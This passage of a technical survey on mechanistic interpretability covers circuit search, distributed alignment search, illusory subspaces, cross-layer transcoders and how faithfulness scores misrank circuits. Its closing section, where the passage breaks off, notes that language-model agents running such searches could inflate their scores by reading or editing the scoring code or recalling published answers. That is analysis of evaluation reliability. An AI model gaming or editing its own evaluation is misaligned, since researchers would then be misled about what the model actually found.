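Choosing the best of many descriptions made the dense models look more interpretable than they are. About an eighth of their weights passed on the original text, but hardly any passed the strictest test. Many more of the sparse models' weights passed it, which supports Drori's view that the problem lies mainly in the pruning. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights tested in Gao's model had no reliable description. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain how it works with the others.

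## Searches that also learn how to read the activations

The searches described so far choose among parts that a model already has, such as heads, neurons or weights. But a model can store something like "the recipient's name came first" as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, none of which means much alone. Some searches therefore also learn a function that translates raw activations into variables a person can name. A good translation can reveal variables that no search over single neurons would find. But learning the translation also allows many more explanations to pass the test, because the search can adjust how it reads the activations until the explanation fits.

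### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a widely used method of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher starts by proposing an algorithm that the model might follow. For IOI, the algorithm could note whether the recipient's name comes first or second, then output the name in that position. DAS looks for the place where the model stores the intermediate variable, in this case the position:

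1. Choose a location, such as the residual stream at the last word, after the ninth layer. In GPT-2 small, the activation there is a list of 768 numbers.
2. Multiply the activation by a rotation matrix R. This describes the same point using new axes, each of which can mix all 768 numbers. Assign the first k coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt. Replace the base prompt's first k coordinates with the source prompt's, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
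4. Work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the model's output closer to that answer, leaving the model's own weights alone.

Suppose the base prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source prompt lists the two names in the opposite order. Swapping only the position variable should make the model choose the second name in the base prompt, "John". Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. It plays the same role as a faithfulness score does for circuits.

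If k is 1, all that matters is a single direction v of length one, and the swap becomes

patched activation = b + (v · s − v · b) v

where b and s are the base and source activations. Choosing one neuron out of 768 gives a search 768 options, but a search for v can adjust 768 numbers continuously. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns k as well.

The original work found perfect alignments for variables representing simple equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another). But the entailment variable turned out to split into representations of individual words, so even a perfect score did not establish what the model was representing.

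### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how changing a model's activations along a direction can change the output as intended, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Such a direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction differs between prompts but has no effect on later computation. The dormant direction has the same value on every normal prompt, but changing that value would change the output.

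With invented numbers, suppose an activation has two coordinates, a disconnected x and a dormant y. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (−2, 0). On prompt B, the logit difference is 3 − 2y, which is normally 3. Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two axes:

1. A's projection onto v is 1.41 and B's is −1.41, a difference of 2.83.
2. Adding 2.83 · v to B's activation adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 2).
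3. Since y is now 2, the logit difference falls to −1 and the model prefers the other name.

| Patch from A into B | Activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | 3 |
| Along x only | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Along y only | (−2, 0) | 3 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 3 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | −1 |

Only the diagonal patch turns the difference in x into a change in y.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden activations of the ninth layer's MLP, which the hand analysis of IOI had not found to be important. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, on names and sentence templates that the training hadn't used.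 Without the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the whole hidden activation increased the logit difference by 8%.

They also computed the patch with random MLP weights, and DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. Random weights have learned nothing about the task, so an effect of this size isn't evidence that the trained MLP has learned anything about it.

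DAS did much better on the residual stream just after that layer. Patching along the direction it found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, which reversed the model's preference. The reduction was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name movers can't read. The only heads writing position information to this direction were those the hand analysis had already identified as the source of that information. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything the model adds at a word has to pass through it.

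### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a disconnected part is not a reason to rule out a direction.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. Given an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit clearly carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that adds nothing to the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 should raise the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the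 remaining vector raises it only to 1.8. They conclude that the test for illusions rejects an obviously correct direction.

This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which means stretching it back to length one. In this network, stretching removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss worse. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, the full effect. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its full effect under the stretched test. Because the network has only one output, every direction that affects that output has the same readable part, so we can't use this network to judge whether the test works.

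Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the score. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they count as a failure to find the variable. In their replication, DAS was 70% accurate in the residual stream and 4% accurate in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues argue that several heads carry the position signal together, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Nobody judging by accuracy would have mistaken the MLP direction for the real variable, but many circuit searches use the logit difference, which would have given it substantial credit.

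Makelov and colleagues also found directions that change a model's factual answers, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model give the source prompt's answer, which is little evidence of how the model stores facts. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the IOI result.

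The two groups still disagree about how to describe a direction like this. Both accept that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 look like the unit that carries the signal. The two-dimensional example can also be described as prompts differing along two diagonal directions whose effects cancel, much like those of the discarded components in pruned circuits. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely to be the general explanation. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task through almost perfect cancellation. They acknowledge that this objection depends on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful units.

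Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily DAS relies on unused pathways. They planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could change the answer if a patch activated them. They then trained DAS on the modified models' residual streams. On a pronoun task, planted pathways that push individual neurons out of their usual range supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On this task, the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbours was worse than chance at detecting these cases.

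A better check was to hold later neurons within their usual range and see whether the answer stayed the same. It worked well for those pathways but was unreliable when each neuron was within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement did, but only after Liu and Chen stopped DAS from using the directions most likely to hold the real signal. These figures are reassuring for ordinary DAS on the residual stream, but they don't cover MLP hidden activations, where Makelov and colleagues found their illusion.

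### With a flexible enough translation, any algorithm fits

A rotation is a fairly restrictive translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
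- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Here, "matches" means that the network and the algorithm give the same answers after every swap of values that real inputs can produce. Roughly, because each input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated function can work like a lookup table. For each combination of prompts in a swap, it can return an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a search can learn such a function from limited data.

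In practice, searches learned very flexible translations even where the last assumption failed. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks to translate the activations of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm for IOI had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the search aligned the algorithm with models of every size. Interchange accuracy was perfect on models with random weights and somewhat lower on the two smaller models after training.

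The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task. A rotation's score followed the model's performance much more closely and approached 100% only at the end. The rotation's score is therefore more informative about the model, because the eight-layer translation's score mostly reflects the translation itself.

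When the training and test prompts used different sets of names, the flexible translation scored poorly on the test set. It also couldn't fit every algorithm in practice. On a small network that compares pairs of inputs, its accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input, probably because the translation was too small.

The claim that a model implements an algorithm therefore depends heavily on which translations the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a rotation could miss a variable that the model stores in a more complicated way, while an unrestricted translation can find variables the model doesn't use. So far, restricting the search to linear translations may have missed little in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks use non-linear representations,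 but nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

Linear translations can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe translations that combine a direction separating the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose one coordinate is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while another is −1 for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. "The man next to the counter" then has the activation (−3, −1), and the same sentence with "woman" has (3, −1). Patching from "woman" into "man" along the diagonal gives (0, 2), so the verb changes from "is" to "are". This makes it look as if the model uses plural verbs for women, which it doesn't. The model does use the number direction, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier illusion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found cases like this in subject-verb agreement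 and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Exact agreement under interventions also doesn't show where the model keeps each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Locating the variables requires separately assigning parts of the model to them.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to predict the output of one of a model's MLP layers from its input. It has many features, but a penalty keeps all but a few inactive on any given word, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and trace circuits through this replacement model.

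A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This is useful when several layers strengthen the same signal, because one feature can represent the signal across all of them. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows that a CLT can also skip steps that the model takes.

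The demonstration uses a tiny two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network works in two steps:

1. Four first-layer neurons detect the ways in which a pair can differ. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its value is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise.
2. A second-layer neuron adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its value is 1 only if both pairs differ.

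The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, then wrote the final answer directly. The resulting circuit omits the second step, even though cutting the connection between the layers in the actual network destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders were just as accurate and recovered that step.

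The training objective explains the difference:

loss = error in reproducing each layer's output + λ · cost of active features

The error term is the same however the CLT produces the right outputs, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. In a common version, a feature's penalty depends on the combined length of all its output weights. Ignoring other details of the penalty, a feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, while two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2. For n layers, the penalties are √n and n. If the penalty only counts active features, writing to more layers doesn't increase it.

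The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also produced different circuits for how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The CLT's circuit looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer circuit combined some memorisation with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". This suggests that the CLT missed something the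 model uses, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps that the model doesn't use. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

A toy network with sixteen possible inputs makes shortcuts unusually easy because a few features can cover every case. A shortcut through a large model might need far more features, which would make training less likely to produce it. The most direct fix would be to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that the penalty for writing to n layers is about n times the penalty for writing to one. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how evenly active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would limit long shortcuts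 but still allow short ones.

### What to restrict and what to report

A claim that a model computes a variable should specify which parts of the model the search covered, which class of translations it could use, how many dimensions it used and whether the search chose that number. "The model stores the name's position along one direction of the residual stream" is a much stronger claim than the same sentence with "after an arbitrary invertible function" added. A rotation of the residual stream is a sensible default unless there is evidence for a more complicated encoding.

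For a learned direction, it helps to report the interchange accuracy, the change in the logit difference, and the effect of patching the whole component. A direction is suspect if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component has almost none. For MLP activations, researchers should also report the effect without the disconnected part and say whether they rescaled the rest. The test prompts should contain names or other content that the training prompts didn't. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score the translation can produce by itself.

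When a CLT's active features are heavily concentrated in the first layers, the circuit may have skipped later steps. Researchers can check a suspicious path by ablating the connection between the layers it bypasses in the original model. If this breaks the behaviour, the circuit has probably left out a step.

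## Choosing among high-scoring circuits

Repeating a search with a different random seed or a new sample of prompts usually returns a different circuit with a similar faithfulness score. Unless the differences between the circuits are trivial, the researcher has to choose which one to publish, and will usually choose the one with the highest score.

### Every explanation of a toy network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every circuit instead of searching. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with tiny multi-layer perceptrons they had trained to compute logic gates. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer on the validation data. In one perceptron, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 perfect circuits.

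They then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be computing. The answer often depends on which activations are counted as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off at 0.3 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off at 0.7 it computes AND. An interpretation is valid if its gates are consistent with one another from the inputs to the output. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

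The answer was no clearer when Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network, as DAS does. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the count covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one.

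These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four input combinations, and the test checks only whether the outputs are right, so a circuit can pass easily. Two circuits that differ by one idle connection also count separately. The competing interpretations are harder to dismiss, since "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" can't both be complete descriptions. In the example above neither is, because the neuron has three levels and each label merges two of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, requiring explanations to account for all of the network's states.

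Preferring the smallest circuit also left more than one candidate, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but it does matter to someone who wants to know which computation the network performs.

### Repeated searches in language models

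Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three GPT-2 tasks. Within each task, the circuits had nearly the same size and KL divergence. The team measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. For each task, the overlap was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 across the 66 pairs.

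Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 share two thirds of their edges, and with an overlap of 0.7 they share 82%. Random circuits of the size used for IOI, about 2.5% of the model's edges, would have an overlap of about 0.013. Circuits found with different seeds therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, but 18% to 33% of each circuit's edges depend on the seed.

Another of their checks suggests which edges those might be. They ablated each edge of a circuit twice, once within the circuit and once in the intact model. Every edge that affected the model also affected the circuit. But some edges affected the circuit slightly and had no effect on the model, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. A search could probably swap edges like these for others without affecting the score.

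Changing the prompts also changes the result of the search. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and searched for a circuit with each. They trace part of the variation to EAP-IG's use of an average gradient, which doesn't account for when the activation changed most. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step.

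Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first of three steps and then stays constant, while the gradients in the three steps are 0, 1 and 1. EAP-IG estimates an effect of 3 × 2/3 = 2. CEAP estimates 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is right because the activation changed only in the first step, when changing it had no effect.

CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The two methods had similar faithfulness scores, so a researcher comparing only the scores would not have noticed that CEAP was more stable.

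### Different edges with the same behaviour

Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must predict "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

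Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. The gap was reliable in all five models but never exceeded 0.032. A researcher who ran one search per band would have seen only the low overlap between bands, and could easily have reported that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

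The study then checked in several ways whether the differences affected behaviour:

- **Adding one band's edges to a common core.** The core contained the edges found in all five conditions. If the edges found only for rare words were specialised, adding them to the core should help mainly with rare words. Across the bands in Pythia-1.4B, such edges raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others.
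- **Testing circuits on each other's prompts.** When a circuit came from one sample of a band and the test prompts from another, its accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample. Yet in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.
- **Swapping activations between bands.** In the four larger models, replacing an activation from one band with one from another made the model give the answer that belonged to the new activation at least 94% of the time.

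To check that these tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant recalling a memorised pair. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the same methods found differences in both edges and behaviour.

Circuits didn't transfer perfectly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two bands of more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The paper attributes this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The study also didn't look for specialisation at particular word positions or within a single component.

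Many studies use a looser, node-level test, which would have hidden most of these differences. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions achieved about 12% accuracy by themselves. Keeping all the other outgoing edges of the same components raised this by 85 points, to about 97%, so a circuit that is missing most of what it needs can look complete under the looser test. This was the largest inflation in the study, and it applies only to the incomplete core. The full circuits had less room to improve, since they averaged 88% in the same model under the strict test. The looser test also can't rank candidates that use the same components with different edges, because it gives them identical scores.

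Researchers can combine several runs instead of choosing one. In this study, keeping the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about 5 points. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

But a majority vote can fail when the model has redundant routes. If three routes work equally well and each run finds one at random, each route's edges appear in about a third of the runs, and the vote may discard all three. Requiring agreement can greatly reduce accuracy, as in Pythia-1.4B, where the strict core kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

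### Circuits that change with the wording

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences when they changed the wording of a task. In GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits for IOI and greater-than also depended on the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be worded in endless ways.

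They also tested the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained. Sparser models had more overlap between templates, but the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount. The sparser models may therefore simply have been reusing more of their parts for everything, rather than merging redundant mechanisms.

The copying study is a reason for caution, because low overlap there didn't imply different mechanisms. But when circuits for similar templates agree well, an unstable search is a much less likely explanation for an overlap near zero. The missing evidence is a systematic test of whether a circuit from one group of templates works on the other. Wu and colleagues do describe one case where a circuit failed to transfer. When they took a circuit from one prompt and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular ones instead.

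Bhaskar and colleagues report a case where circuits did transfer between prompt formats. They asked CodeLlama-13B to evaluate Boolean expressions, using either an instruction or worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79% | 75% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 76% | 87% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 73% | 68% |
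| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82% | 89% |

The overlap between the first two circuits is only 0.35, yet each works fairly well in the other's format. The 653 edges they share also work fairly well on their own. Because this comparison used one circuit per format, we can't tell how much of the difference would have appeared between two searches in the same format.

A candidate's average score can therefore hide a template on which it fails, so it makes sense to compare candidates on each template separately. Comparing scores across individual prompts is less useful. Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges that missed the model's behaviour on a single prompt by 27%, while a larger circuit for the same prompt missed it by about 8,000%. Extreme values like this mostly came from dividing by a number close to zero, as in the tests by Miller and colleagues, so the gap between circuit and model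 before division is a fairer comparison.

### How often the score prefers the worse circuit

When candidates do differ in quality, the score should at least identify the better one. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does, using EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask for each edge. They ran each method 30 times on four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, greater-than, completing a Python function's documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. They also used ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models with built-in circuits. Every resulting circuit had as many edges as the task's reference circuit (or as many heads, for acronyms), so no candidate could score higher by being larger.

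They then measured each circuit on two separate sets of 100 prompts. On the validation set they computed the faithfulness score F, the negative of the KL divergence, so that higher is better. On the test set they computed

Q = the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model

They counted agreement with the model even when the model was wrong. On the greater-than task, they instead counted whether the circuit gave a later year. They ran each prompt three times, with replacement activations from three different prompts. Q measures behaviour and doesn't depend on the published circuits being the best ones. The IOI circuit had a Q of 99%. The documentation circuit had a Q of only 34%, and several searches found circuits that scored higher than that one.

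A pair counts as misranked when F and Q prefer different circuits. When the score used resample ablation, the results on the pretrained models were:

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The misranking rate across all methods was 18.0%. With the same circuits and Q, it rose to 27.6% when the score used mean ablation and 41.2% when it used zero ablation. In the InterpBench models, the corresponding rates were 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%.

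The published misranking rates include pairs with equal Q, which can't count as misranked. On the pretrained models, 822 of the 5,316 pairs were tied. Without them, the rates are 21.3% for resample ablation, 32.6% for mean ablation and 48.8% for zero ablation. A coin toss would misrank half of the remaining pairs, so on these circuits a score based on zero ablation predicted Q hardly better than chance.

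Using a different formula didn't solve the problem. With resample ablation, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs, and a similar score based on probabilities misranked 17.6%. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, where each pair counts once per type of ablation. In 144 of those, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was at least five points lower. Agreement among the scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because Geng and colleagues calculated all three from the same ablated runs.

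### How serious the misrankings are

Q is itself an ablation measure, computed by running the circuit with everything else resampled, so a circuit could have a high Q because it happens to work well with the resampled activations. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q doesn't identify the true mechanism. When the score misranks two circuits, it therefore disagrees with Q, but the circuit with the higher Q isn't necessarily the more faithful one.

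The results for mean and zero ablation are hard to interpret because Q always used resampling, so scores based on the other two methods were compared with a different kind of test. If Q had used zero ablation, the scores based on resampling might have been poor predictors of it. The 18.0% figure is the most informative because both measurements used resampling.

F and Q also measure different things. Suppose the model always gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. Circuit A gives "Mary" 0.6 on every prompt. Circuit B gives "Mary" 0.9 on nine prompts out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth. Circuit A always agrees with the model's answer, so its Q is 100%, but its KL divergence is 0.23. Circuit B has a Q of 90% and an average divergence of 0.06. Ranking B above A counts as a misranking with a loss of ten points, but B matches the model exactly on most prompts, and it isn't obvious that A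 describes the model better.

Most of the losses were small. With resample ablation, the score misranked 959 pairs on the pretrained models. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 pairs had a loss of five points or more. On three of the four tasks, Q comes from 300 answers, so the median loss is a difference of two answers, which another 100 prompts could easily reverse. The misranking rates count every difference in Q larger than a rounding error. To tell how many of these are real failures of the score, we would need to know how often Q ranks a pair differently on another set of prompts.

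The candidates' similarity also helps explain the differences between methods. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate, but its circuits for IOI and greater-than had an average Q of 98.1% and 99.7%, so they would have been hard to rank with any score.

The losses were sometimes large when the candidate circuits varied more. Among circuits made by random swaps, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least five points. On the greater-than task, switching the score to zero ablation raised the misranking rate for these circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points. A researcher can therefore use a resampling score to discard poor circuits, but a small lead in the score is a weak reason to prefer one good circuit to another.

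### Restoring the original context

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, the change in a component's inputs when the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit that tolerates this change better than another may score higher even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately.

To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose Q differed by at least half a point. The score had to prefer the worse circuit on both the validation and the test prompts. They then gave the circuits back part of their normal input:

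1. Run the intact model on each prompt and store its activations.
2. Choose some of the components that receive ablated inputs.
3. Score both circuits again, but use the stored activations for the ablated edges into those components. Leave every other replacement as it was.
4. Check whether the score now prefers the circuit with the higher Q.

They started by restoring the inputs of 80% of the eligible components, then tried 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten random choices at each level. They counted a reversal only if the same choice also worked on the test prompts. At least one choice succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that the score had misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% was enough. In those cases, the first successful choice typically restored 17 edges into a single component.

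These results show that a few replaced inputs can decide which circuit scores higher. They are weaker evidence that context distortion caused the misrankings, because each pair had up to 50 chances to reverse. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. Confirming each reversal on new prompts shows that it didn't depend on the original prompts, but doesn't account for the number of attempts.

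The study ran no matched random controls, according to its appendix. One useful control would be to run the same procedure on pairs of circuits that the score had ranked correctly and count how often the worse circuit then scored higher. If that happened in nearly all of these pairs too, the 96 reversals would show only that close rankings are easy to disturb.

They also didn't measure Q again after restoring the activations. The stored activations come from the intact model and may contain information that the circuit couldn't compute alone, so the new scores partly measure what the rest of the model contributes. This problem is greater when 80% of the inputs are restored than when 5% are. Context distortion remains a plausible cause of misranking, but we can't tell from this experiment what share of misrankings it explains.

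### The best of a thousand candidates

Even if scores are accurate on average, the highest score found in a search will be too high. Suppose 1,000 circuits all have a true score of 85%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The highest measured score is therefore about 91.5% on average, 6.5 points above the circuit's true score.

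| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a rough count is enough. But it is already considerable with ten candidates, and many studies use more than ten seeds.

If the candidates differ in quality, the winner will usually be better than average, but by less than its measured lead, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement error is still 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points, and the best of 1,000 appears about 7.2 points above average. On average, 1² / (1² + 2²), or a fifth, of that lead is real, so the winner is about 1.4 points better than the average candidate and the other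 5.8 points are error.

Real searches differ from this model in two ways that have opposite effects on the overstatement. Circuits from the same search share many edges, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.75 between every pair, the overstatement for 1,000 equally good candidates falls by half, to 3.2 points. But ACDC and Edge Pruning follow the score closely instead of picking candidates at random, so they can find circuits with errors that a random sample of the same size would hardly ever contain.

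### What fresh prompts can correct

The usual remedy is to score the winning circuit again on prompts that the search hasn't used. This removes the part of the overstatement that comes from the choice of prompts. Each new set of prompts works only once. If a researcher scores ten finalists on the new prompts and reports the best, those prompts have become part of the search, and the chosen circuit has to be scored again on another set.

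Testing on fresh prompts can't remove errors that come from the ablation. Suppose the 2-point error in the example has two independent sources. The choice of prompts contributes a standard deviation of 1 point, and how well each circuit happens to suit the ablation contributes 1.73 points, so the squares add up to 4. On average, the winner's 6.5-point overstatement splits in proportion to those squares, with 1.6 points from the prompts and 4.9 from the ablation. On fresh prompts with the same ablation, the winner would score about 89.9%, which is still 4.9 points above the true figure of 85%. The small drop from 91.5% could therefore wrongly suggest that the original score was nearly accurate.

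Geng and colleagues found misrankings that persisted when the prompts changed. For the restoration test, they looked for pairs in which the score ranked the worse circuit higher on both prompt sets, with a gap in Q of at least half a point. They found at least one such pair in 51 of the 56 combinations of task and search method.

When several circuits still have similar scores on fresh prompts, the researcher can compare them prompt by prompt and treat them as tied unless the difference is clearly larger than the variation between prompts. The researcher can then report how many searches they ran and how often each edge appeared, instead of presenting the top scorer as the circuit for the task.

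Disagreement between runs can also be evidence about the model. If half of the circuits send a signal through one head and half through another, the model may have two redundant routes. The researcher can check this by ablating each head alone in the intact model, then both together.

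## Searches run by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model with tools, which let it read files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next. When an agent searches for an explanation, it usually works in a loop: it proposes something, runs an experiment, reads the score and revises. ACDC and MechRL also work in loops, but all they can do is remove edges. An agent has other ways to raise a score:

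- It may be able to read the code that computes the score, or even edit it.
- It can write its explanation in prose, which ablation alone can't score.
- It may recall a published explanation from its training data instead of deriving one.

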